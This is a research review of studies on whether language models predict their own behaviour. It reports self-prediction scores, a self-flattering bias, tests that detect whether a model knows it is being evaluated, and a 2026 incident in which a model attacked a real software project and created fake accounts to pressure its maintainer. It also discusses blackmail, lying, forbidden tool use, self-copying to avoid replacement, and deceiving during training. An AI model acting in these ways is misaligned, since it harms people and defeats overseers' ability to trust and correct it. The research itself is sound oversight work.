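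The measured history gave no sign of privileged access either. An outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, scored +0.28 when predicting a model from its history, while the model itself scored +0.19 with the same history. Sonnet 4 might be better at reading these histories, so the researchers also had six models read one another's. The models scored +0.24 when predicting from their own history and +0.25 when predicting from another model's.

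Naming the model to be predicted made no difference when the task was to predict exam accuracy by subject. Six models predicted their own accuracy and one another's, with each model identified by name, and the other five all predicted Llama 3.3's strong and weak subjects better than Llama 3.3 did.

The generic question still described the situation as happening to "you", so a model might have simulated itself and reported the result as a fact about AI agents. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote everything except the test items in the third person. When the items were shown, all versions scored between +0.32 and +0.38 on the subset used for this check. When only a description was given, the rewrite removed the generic question's lead, and both versions scored below +0.10. That lead therefore depends on wording, but asking about the model itself gave no clear benefit in either case.

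The highest score, +0.53, came from the average measured behaviour of the other models. Comparing this method with asking the model isn't fair, because someone has to run the test on other models first, which is impossible for a situation nobody has built a test for. Blandfort and Pawar use the average mainly to work out how much of a model's behaviour is specific to that model.

### How much there was to know

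If all models behave alike, knowing about AI assistants in general is enough to predict any of them, and self-knowledge has nothing to add. The researchers estimated the model-specific share of behaviour as

$$\text{share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation it accounts for. With a ceiling of 0.90, the share is about 0.04 if the other models' average correlates with the model's rates at 0.88, and 0.75 if it correlates at 0.45.

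| Behaviour tested | Model-specific share | Asked about itself, exact items | Asked about AI agents in general, exact items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.40 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.38 |
| Giving in to pushback | intermediate | +0.37 | +0.43 |
| Lying under pressure | intermediate | +0.20 | +0.37 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.43 |
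| Handing an airline customer to a human | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| Favouring applicants by demographic group | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| Breaking an airline's policy for a customer | 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | not reported | +0.18 | +0.27 |

Models find the same exam subjects hard, so a model with perfect self-knowledge could hardly predict its accuracy better than one that knew only which subjects are hard. The lack of a self-advantage on exam accuracy is therefore weak evidence against self-knowledge. It is stronger evidence on tests where models differ more, because self-knowledge would have shown up there if the models had it and could report it.

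The share is an upper bound on what self-knowledge could add, since a model may be unable to report some of its peculiarities. The share also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

The two airline tests complicate the paper's conclusion. They have large model-specific shares, and in both, the correlation was 0.20 higher for the personal question than for the generic one. But each model's correlation is based on only seven situations, so the gap could easily be chance. The models also saw only the opening state of each task, not the many turns in which a simulated customer pressed them. A low score may therefore reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long conversation. The forbidden-tool test has the same limitation. In the blackmail test, however, the models saw the full instructions and every email, and most still predicted a rate of almost 0%.

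The demographic test is probably the most informative, because the share is large and the models saw everything that defined each case. They predicted how much more or less often they would approve, say, a loan for one kind of applicant than for another. The personal and generic questions tied at +0.26. The personal answers contained a little information that the other models' average behaviour lacked (partial correlation +0.15, interval +0.05 to +0.26). This could be a trace of self-knowledge, or the models could just have read the cases well in a way that the other models happened not to.

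### A flattering bias

Asking a model about itself did change the rates it predicted. On the six tests where a high rate means harmful conduct, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when given a description of the test and 9 points when given the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, by 7 points with a description and 2 points with the exact items. A general tendency to give low numbers can't explain both shifts.

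The answers suggest that models interpret the two questions differently. They tend to state a policy when asked what they would do, and to estimate a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. In the wording experiment, 72% of their answers from a description were exactly zero when the question was about themselves, compared with 49% when it was about AI agents in general. A more explicit question lowered the predictions. Gemini's average prediction fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek's from 44% to 8%, once the description of the points test said that the behaviour was picking a wrong answer to earn points.

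The generic question produces less biased predictions on average than the personal one, but the individual errors are no smaller. When models were given the exact items, their predictions averaged 2 points too low for the generic question and 9 points too low for the personal one, but the typical error was about the same size, at 24 and 23 points. The generic errors went in both directions, so they mostly cancelled out in the average. On the points test, for example, models working from a description overestimated the rate for AI agents by 31 points, while their estimates for themselves were 2 points too low. Blandfort and Pawar call the item-informed generic question the best-calibrated form they found, but this is true only of its average bias.

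Models might have accurate information about their true rates but not report it. To test this, the researchers used a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, not which ones, and the researchers estimate the rate of the sensitive behaviour by comparing counts for lists with and without it. In the six smaller models, these estimates did not correlate with behaviour. Asking in slang that treated the misconduct as normal ended one model's denial on the forbidden-tool test and produced a correlation of +0.47, but it failed on the others. Concealment seems to explain some of the flat denials, but the evidence doesn't fully separate it from ignorance.

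### Larger models, reasoning and recognised tests

The frontier models were not detectably better than the smaller models at describing themselves. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the correlation between predictions from a description and actual behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models (interval −0.12 to +0.17). The researchers had planned to claim that any advantage was below 0.05, but the data were too imprecise to support this. Across the twelve entries, those with higher exam accuracy tended to predict themselves better from a description (correlation +0.48, p ≈ 0.12). With so few models, a real improvement with scale remains quite possible.

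Reasoning helped some models predict, but it helped at least as much when the question was about AI agents in general:

| Change in correlation with reasoning on | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| About itself, description only | −0.16 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| About itself, exact items | −0.03 | +0.06 | +0.19 |
| About AI agents in general, exact items | −0.05 | +0.26 | +0.28 |

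The most likely explanation is that reasoning let GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek work through the test items more carefully. Reasoning also changed the behaviour they had to predict, and it could change whether a model answered. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 5 refused one question about its record of forbidden tool use, but it answered it with reasoning on. The study covers only low-effort reasoning, so it doesn't show what longer reasoning would do.

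The scoring also leaves out some cases where a model would have been right to say it would never misbehave. In nine combinations of model and test, the model never misbehaved in any condition. For instance, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in 20 runs of each of the 24 blackmail, leaking and lethal scenarios. The researchers excluded these nine combinations from both the scores and the bias figures because there was no variation to predict. The published averages may therefore make self-reports from the best-behaved models look less accurate than they are.

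A model that predicts its behaviour correctly in a test may still be wrong outside it, because it may have recognised the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. These scores measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, and don't establish that models think about whether they are being tested unprompted or act on it.

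If a model recognizes that it is being tested, this could distort a comparison of its self-description with its behavior in either direction. If it behaves well only because it has detected the test, its description would look accurate but fail in real use. If it misbehaves because it treats the scenario as having no real stakes, its description would look too favorable, even if it correctly described what the model does when the stakes are real. Blandfort and Pawar did not control for this. They also used public tests, which may have been in the models' training data, but familiarity with the items should have made prediction easier.

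### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models describe assistants in general partly because nothing in training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point. The obvious remedy is to train a model on a record of its own behaviour, but training changes the model, so the record may go out of date as the model learns it.

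In an example with invented rates, a model gives in to pushback at different rates in three subjects, and its developers train it to state those rates.

| Subject (invented rates) | Rate before training | Rate the model states after training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Law | 40% | 40% | 28% |
| Chemistry | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The model has learned its record perfectly, but it now describes its earlier self. Its statements are 12 points too high on average. If the developers went back to the original model and trained it on the new rates of 36%, 28% and 20%, its behaviour might come out at 26%, 23% and 20%. Its statements would still be 5 points too high on average. The process ends only at a fixed point, where training on a set of rates $b$ produces a model that behaves at those same rates:

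$$F(b) = b$$

Here $F(b)$ is the original model's behaviour after training on $b$. Repeated rounds might approach such a point, as they do in this example, or they might overshoot each time and never settle.

Correlation would miss the problem, because the stated rates correlate perfectly with both the old and the new behaviour.

For the real experiment, Blandfort and Pawar needed a behaviour on which models differ. They used yes-or-no questions that Anthropic had generated with language models, covering 151 categories of traits and opinions. In some questions "yes" expresses the trait, and in others "no" does. A model with a habit of saying yes will affirm a trait more often when "yes" expresses it, and the difference is its acquiescence gap. If it affirms a trait 70% of the time when that means saying yes and 50% when it means saying no, the gap is 20 points. Models tend to affirm the same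 traits, but their acquiescence gaps show little similarity.

In training, each of four models saw a few example questions and learned to state how many out of 100 similar ones it would answer with yes. The researchers then measured its behaviour again and tested its predictions on 40 categories left out of training:

| Model | Correlation with own gaps before training | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its old behaviour | Average change in the gap |
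|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models learned to predict their gaps much better, but training also changed the gaps, by an average of 27 percentage points in Llama. The paper says that Llama therefore partly describes the model it was before training. The table suggests that this is true of Qwen instead, since Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better than its old. If the paper has swapped the two columns, it is true of Llama and not Qwen. Either way, the figures show a lag in only one of the two models whose behaviour changed most. Because the figures are correlations, they also can't show whether the stated levels were out of date, as in the invented example. The experiment is good evidence that training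 changes the behaviour a model is learning to predict, but weaker evidence that the model's statements lag behind. It stopped after one round, so nobody knows whether repeated training would settle.

### How far the training carries over

Learning about their gaps helped the models little on the four original tests that have before-and-after comparisons. Gemma's predictions from a description improved by 0.41 on the demographic test, the largest gain of that kind from this training. But training also made Gemma more typical, so the other models' average behaviour predicted it better too, by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be self-knowledge, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for the other three models. The tests of exam accuracy and giving in to pushback showed no consistent improvement. With exact items on the forbidden-tool test, Gemma went from +0.12 to +0.72 while Llama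 went from +0.51 to −0.13, so single results of this kind are not very reliable.

The researchers also trained models to predict properties of their next reply to a single prompt, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama's accuracy on unfamiliar categories rose from 46% to 74%, and Qwen3-30B's from 34% to 70%. But the training hardly improved the models' descriptions of how they behave across situations. Llama's correlation rose from +0.18 to +0.19, and Qwen's from +0.13 to +0.20.

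Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible reason, which they label as interpretation. When a model reads a prompt, its internal activity may already contain information about the coming reply, and training only has to connect that information to the model's statement. A rate across hundreds of situations isn't present in the processing of any one prompt, so a model can only memorise it. They suggest testing this by showing a model all the items of a condition at once and asking for the overall rate. If combining many cases is the hard part, it should do worse than a model asked about each item separately.

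Evidence from another experiment suggests that a model's statements can keep up with its changing behaviour when each question concerns a particular prompt. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its response would change if they removed something from the prompt, such as a hint in an exam question. The correct answers came from the model's behaviour before training, and the researchers never updated them. They did add a penalty for moving away from that behaviour:

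$$\text{loss} = \text{error in the explanations} + \lambda \, KL(\text{original behaviour} \parallel \text{current behaviour})$$

With the penalty, the model's behaviour still changed somewhat. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. It had therefore learned more than the labels it was trained on. Without the penalty, behaviour changed more and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

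Guo and colleagues think the model learns to produce its explanations with the same internal processing that produces its behaviour. When they copied internal activity from one prompt to another, the copies that changed the behaviour most also tended to change the explanation most. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. But the model was always given the prompt it was asked about, so it could process that specific case. It can't do this when the question is about a rate over many situations. Adding the same penalty to Blandfort and Pawar's training on rates would show whether it also helps there.

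A developer might instead ask a model beforehand how training will change it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of a larger study of which training data make models misbehave. A model saw a description of itself, its current failure rate and 100 of the training examples, then estimated the chance that the training would clearly increase a given fault, such as deception. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.448, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

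How well the models predicted themselves may have little to do with self-knowledge. They were weaker than the frontier models used as outside forecasters, and even those scored only between 0.48 and 0.65. A simple statistical model predicted the changes fairly well, scoring 0.80. It combined an AI auditor's reading of the training data, how often each fault had emerged in other models, and how often the target model already showed it.

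## Whether stated intentions match later actions

The models in Blandfort and Pawar's study were poor at estimating a rate over many situations. Stating what they intend to do in one task that is about to start should be easier. People do this moderately well. Across many psychological studies, people's stated intentions correlate with their later behaviour at about 0.47, whereas broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) used these figures as benchmarks for 11 models on four tasks.

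### The same conversation or a new one

The tasks were a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of sycophancy modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, a test of honesty based on the confidence a model states at two stages, and a test of implicit bias. Before each task, the model filled in a questionnaire. One version, based on the Theory of Planned Behaviour, covered the specific action, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in the card game. The other was the Big Five inventory, which covers general traits such as caution.

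The researchers tested each model under about 54 conditions that varied in temperature, random seed and system prompt. The specific questionnaire came in two opposite forms, such as one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains. The researchers correlated each model's statements with its behaviour across these conditions. They never instructed the model to act as it had said it would.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation for the specific questions was +0.40 on the first three tasks, which is within the human range. For the Big Five traits, it was at most +0.07. Only 3 of the 88 Big Five correlations were statistically significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those three were in the wrong direction.

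The researchers then put the task in a new conversation with no trace of the questionnaire:

| Task | Match, same conversation | Match, separate conversations | Stability of self-reports | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

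The last two columns give the correlations between a model's statements in the two settings and between its actions in them. The honesty row uses the model's attitude towards the behaviour, which is the main predictor of honesty under the theory, and the other rows use its stated intention.

### Consistency with words already written

If a model has written that it intends to keep its answer when a group disagrees, that statement is part of the input for its next answer and can influence that answer much as an instruction would. The model may then do what it said because it said it. Even asking the question can have this effect. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it without being told to.

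The sycophancy results fit this explanation. The models described themselves fairly similarly in both settings, but their behaviour in one setting was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. Removing the questionnaire therefore changed what they did. Across all tasks, the match for Qwen 235B fell from +0.72 to −0.14.

A more direct test would be to replace the model's questionnaire answers with the opposite ones before the task begins. If the model's behaviour followed the replacement answers, the original agreement between answers and behaviour would have come from the model staying consistent with the text. If its behaviour still matched its original answers, those answers would have contained some information about how it behaves.

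A model may not act on an intention it stated earlier in the same conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to do the reverse of what it had said, with a correlation of −0.53 between its stated intentions and its later actions.

The honesty results are the best evidence for a link between stated intentions and later actions that doesn't depend on shared text, though Kocielnik and colleagues call this evidence provisional. Models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. With the tasks pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku (+0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (+0.66) kept a clearly positive match across separate conversations.

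The strong result for implicit bias is a stable mismatch, in which models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more stereotyped answers. The scoring may make this result look more informative than it is, because the researchers reverse the sign of the behaviour score depending on which of two opposite policies the questionnaire described. Suppose a model always endorses unbiased sorting, rejects biased sorting, and sorts by stereotype. Its behaviour never varies, but after the reversal its score is low whenever it endorsed the policy and high whenever it rejected it, which gives a correlation of −1. A correlation that persists after separation may therefore show only that a model's usual behaviour agrees, or disagrees, with what it usually says. It doesn't show that the model can tell which situations will change its behaviour.

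Giving the models 30 different personas made their self-reports more stable across conversations, but no model's self-reports began to match its actions where they hadn't before. For honesty, the correlation fell from +0.53 to +0.38. A company that gives its chatbot a persona may therefore get a more consistent self-description that predicts the chatbot's behavior no better.

### Commitments that never vary

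A model's stated intention may give no indication of which cases will go wrong, even when it remains in the model's context. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked three open models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. The models then faced such a conflict in one of 12 regulated fields, chose from a list of actions, and received a message challenging their choice.

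A judge model rated the models' stated commitment to the policy as strong or absolute in every run. After the challenge, Gemma 4 31B still broke the policy in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 6.2%.

The models said before every case that they would follow the policy, and they did so at least 93% of the time. Because they always gave the same reply, their replies could not be used to predict which cases would end in violations. Without a persona and a set of invented memories about resisting pressure, Gemma's compliance fell from 97.1% to 91.2%, but its stated commitment stayed at the top of the scale. Every run included the question about commitment, so the experiment can't show whether stating a commitment made the models more compliant.

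### General self-descriptions

The poor results for the Big Five could mean that human personality traits are unsuitable for describing language models. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* with 300 questions about habits that people notice in chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. Their answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

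Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300, and three language models rated all 2,500. The human and model ratings agreed moderately well on how the 25 models differed (average correlation 0.51), so the differences were real. The 25 models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

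Noise in the human ratings explains little of the mismatch between them and the models' self-reports. Even with that noise, perfect self-reports would have correlated with the ratings at between 0.55 and 0.78. The ratings were most reliable for guardedness, yet self-reports of guardedness correlated with them at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

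Verbosity was the partial exception, at 0.40, but with only 25 models the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70, so even this result is uncertain. A model's self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words it wrote (0.12) and was more closely related to how much unrequested material people felt they were getting.

Self-reports can place each of the 25 models correctly only if all of them use the five-point scale the same way. A model could estimate exactly how often it adds disclaimers and still misjudge whether that counts as a lot. A more basic problem with the self-reports is that when Contreras measured the same habits with short scenarios instead of direct statements, the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders.

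Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched statements to behaviour more closely. They rewrote items from psychological questionnaires as statements about the advice a model gives, such as that it recommends trying to see the other person's side. From these statements they built 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice and the model must favour one of two actions. They compared 25 models' agreement with the statements to the advice those models gave, using only scenarios on which people disagreed.

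All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of a seven-point scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a score below the midpoint doesn't imply a rate below 50% in these scenarios. A model could sincerely favour thinking before acting and still tell users to act quickly in many close calls. The self-reports also often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice than others, which is stronger evidence of a mismatch.

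### Preferences that carry over into advice

Stated preferences sometimes predict behaviour very well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They asked each model to choose between every pair of 72 entities that a user might donate to, five times per pair, and ranked the entities from the choices. They measured behaviour in separate queries and kept reasoning to a minimum, so neither earlier answers in the conversation nor long deliberation can explain the results.

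| Behaviour | Rank correlation with stated preference |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | 0.57 to 0.83 |

All five models refused more often when the request involved entities they ranked low. This is good evidence that a preference a model states in one conversation can predict how it acts in another.

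However, the first row is a fairly easy test, because "Which of these do you prefer?" and "Which of these should I donate to?" are nearly the same question in the same format. The donation advice matched the pairwise preferences slightly better than the models' own direct rankings of 36 entities did (0.91 to 0.92). The refusal result is more impressive because refusing is a different kind of act, which the models had not been asked about.

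The preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. In one test, a correct answer to a reading question would supposedly earn money for a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. For the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. The researchers found no effect on 53 assistant tasks and 16 hacking challenges, which the models did as agents with tools, but that test was too small to detect an effect as slight as the one on reading questions.

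These weak effects don't contradict anything the models said. A model that prefers one charity to another hasn't predicted that it will work harder for the one it prefers, and perhaps a well-trained assistant shouldn't work harder for it. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* therefore identifies where preferences influence behaviour, but doesn't test whether models can predict where they will. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also describes a gap between models' preferences and their behaviour, and cautions that preference-seeking could still appear in settings it didn't cover.

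A model's stated preferences can also differ from its choices when it has something to gain. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models without a persona expressed more concern for others and the environment in separate questions than they showed in games, where they favoured their own payoff. Their choices in one game helped predict their choices in another. A model's past actions in a similar situation are probably a better guide to what it will do than its stated values.

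### From described scenarios to agents with tools

Most of these experiments use text for both the statement and the behaviour. An agent can also read files, send messages and run code over many steps. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argues that a model's answer to a described scenario is unlikely to represent what the same model does as an agent, because the two situations differ in four ways:

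- The description is short and states the important facts, while an agent has to find them among a mass of other material.
- The model answering a question usually picks from a few listed options, while an agent builds its own course of action out of small steps, each of which may look harmless.
- The answer is a single reply, while an agent acts, sees the result and adapts.
- The software around an agent adds memory, plans and prompts, all of which change how the model processes the situation.

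The paper illustrates the first difference with a model about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that it will be retired tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, and has to say whether it would. In the agent version, the news is in a cheerful email about a new release, surrounded by lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Nothing mentions copying, so the agent would have to notice both the threat and the opportunity itself.

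The evidence for the argument is uneven, and the paper calls it preliminary. Some of it concerns only ability. One set of prompts and tools raised a model's success on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%, but a model that can do more won't necessarily act against its stated intentions. The findings on refusals are more relevant. The paper cites Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models acting as agents often carry out harmful requests that they refuse in chat, and Kumar and colleagues, who found much the same for agents that operate a web browser. These results show that a model's behavior in chat is a poor guide to its behavior with tools. They don't directly test models' forecasts of their own actions, because a model that refuses a request in chat has not said what it would do as an agent.

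Blandfort and Pawar's results partly support the first of the four differences. Seeing the exact test items improved models' predictions about themselves, but the predictions were still poor.

The paper's argument is strongest against using a questionnaire to certify an agent as safe in general. It accepts that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat. This is consistent with the close match between preferences and donation advice.

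### The July incident and its replay

In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI says it caused no real-world harm.

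AISI's first technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, left it uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that its targets were real. In October, AISI replayed the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. During the task, it often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently. AISI (2026) explains in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the findings matter beyond testing because models increasingly carry out long tasks without human supervision.

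When the model said "this would harm real people", it was judging the attack, not saying whether it would carry it out. Similarly, a driver who says that speeding is dangerous hasn't promised to keep to the limit. The replay is strong evidence that a model's correct judgement about an act doesn't reliably prevent the act, but it is weaker evidence about how well models predict their own actions.

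To test self-prediction, the researchers would have to ask the model how often it would attack if it faced the situation 100 times. Suppose it attacks in 50 of 100 runs. A model with good self-knowledge would call the attack harmful and predict that it would attack about half the time. A model that called the attack harmful but predicted no attacks would have sound judgement and poor self-knowledge. An overseer who asks only whether an act is wrong can't tell these two models apart.

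### Three explanations for a mismatch

A model's actions may differ from its forecast or stated intention because it lacks accurate information about how it tends to act, because the situation changed between the statement and the action, or because it deliberately gave a false answer. Each cause calls for a different remedy.

Ignorance is the most broadly supported explanation for why models misdescribe their own behavior. In Contreras's data, self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the length of replies. Hiding bad habits would not explain this, because a model has little reason to conceal how long its replies are. Agents also overestimate their chances of success even when an honest, lower estimate would help them earn more. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predict one another about as well as they predict themselves, which also supports ignorance.

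A model that knows itself well can also mispredict its actions because it is wrong about its circumstances. Anthropic describes four other incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by one partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A sincere and otherwise accurate forecast that it would never attack a real system could have failed there because Claude had been misinformed.

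A change in context best explains the sycophancy results, because the models' behaviour changed when the questionnaire was removed while their self-descriptions stayed fairly stable. It may also partly explain the Mythos 5 results. The direct question made the model consider harm, whereas during the task it was pursuing a goal and often concluded that nobody real was involved. But Järviniemi and colleagues found its reasons for that conclusion invalid, so its claim that the situation was simulated may have been partly a justification for something it was going to do anyway. If the belief drives the attacks, convincing the model that its target is real should make them rarer. But if the attacks continued after the model was told this, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model might not have believed it.

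Researchers could measure the effect of context by pausing a run shortly before the decision and making two copies. They would ask one copy what it will do next and let the other continue. If forecasts made at that point were accurate and forecasts from a written description were not, the change of context would explain the difference. If both kinds of forecast were inaccurate, it would be more likely that the model does not know what it will do or misreports it.

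Deliberate misreporting is the hardest to establish, because it requires evidence that the model had the right answer and gave another. It could explain the favourable slant that Blandfort and Pawar found in models' predictions about themselves, but so could training that teaches models to describe themselves as careful and fair whatever they do. Contreras suggests that such training is one reason self-reports of caution are so uninformative. The reasons for refusals that Slama and colleagues collected are similarly ambiguous. Some models declined to answer reading questions, saying that helping would be cheating, when the pattern of refusals suggested that they disliked the entity that would benefit. Their explanation was wrong, but they were lying only if they had access to the right one.

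*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* treats deception as a serious reason to distrust models' answers. It adds that a model has a stronger incentive to deceive during training, which could change its goals, than during an assessment that only measures its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried to uncover hidden rates with indirect questions but found none that tracked behaviour in the smaller models. None of these studies shows a model knowingly mispredicting its own behaviour.

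Researchers could test whether a model knowingly misreports its intentions by varying what depends on its answer. They could tell the model in some runs that a high predicted rate of misconduct will lead to retraining, and in others that nobody will act on its answer. If the forecasts were accurate when nobody would act on them but lower when retraining was at stake, the difference would be hard to explain by the model's ignorance of its own behavior. The forecasts would also need to stay the same under irrelevant changes of wording, because models' answers often shift with the phrasing alone.
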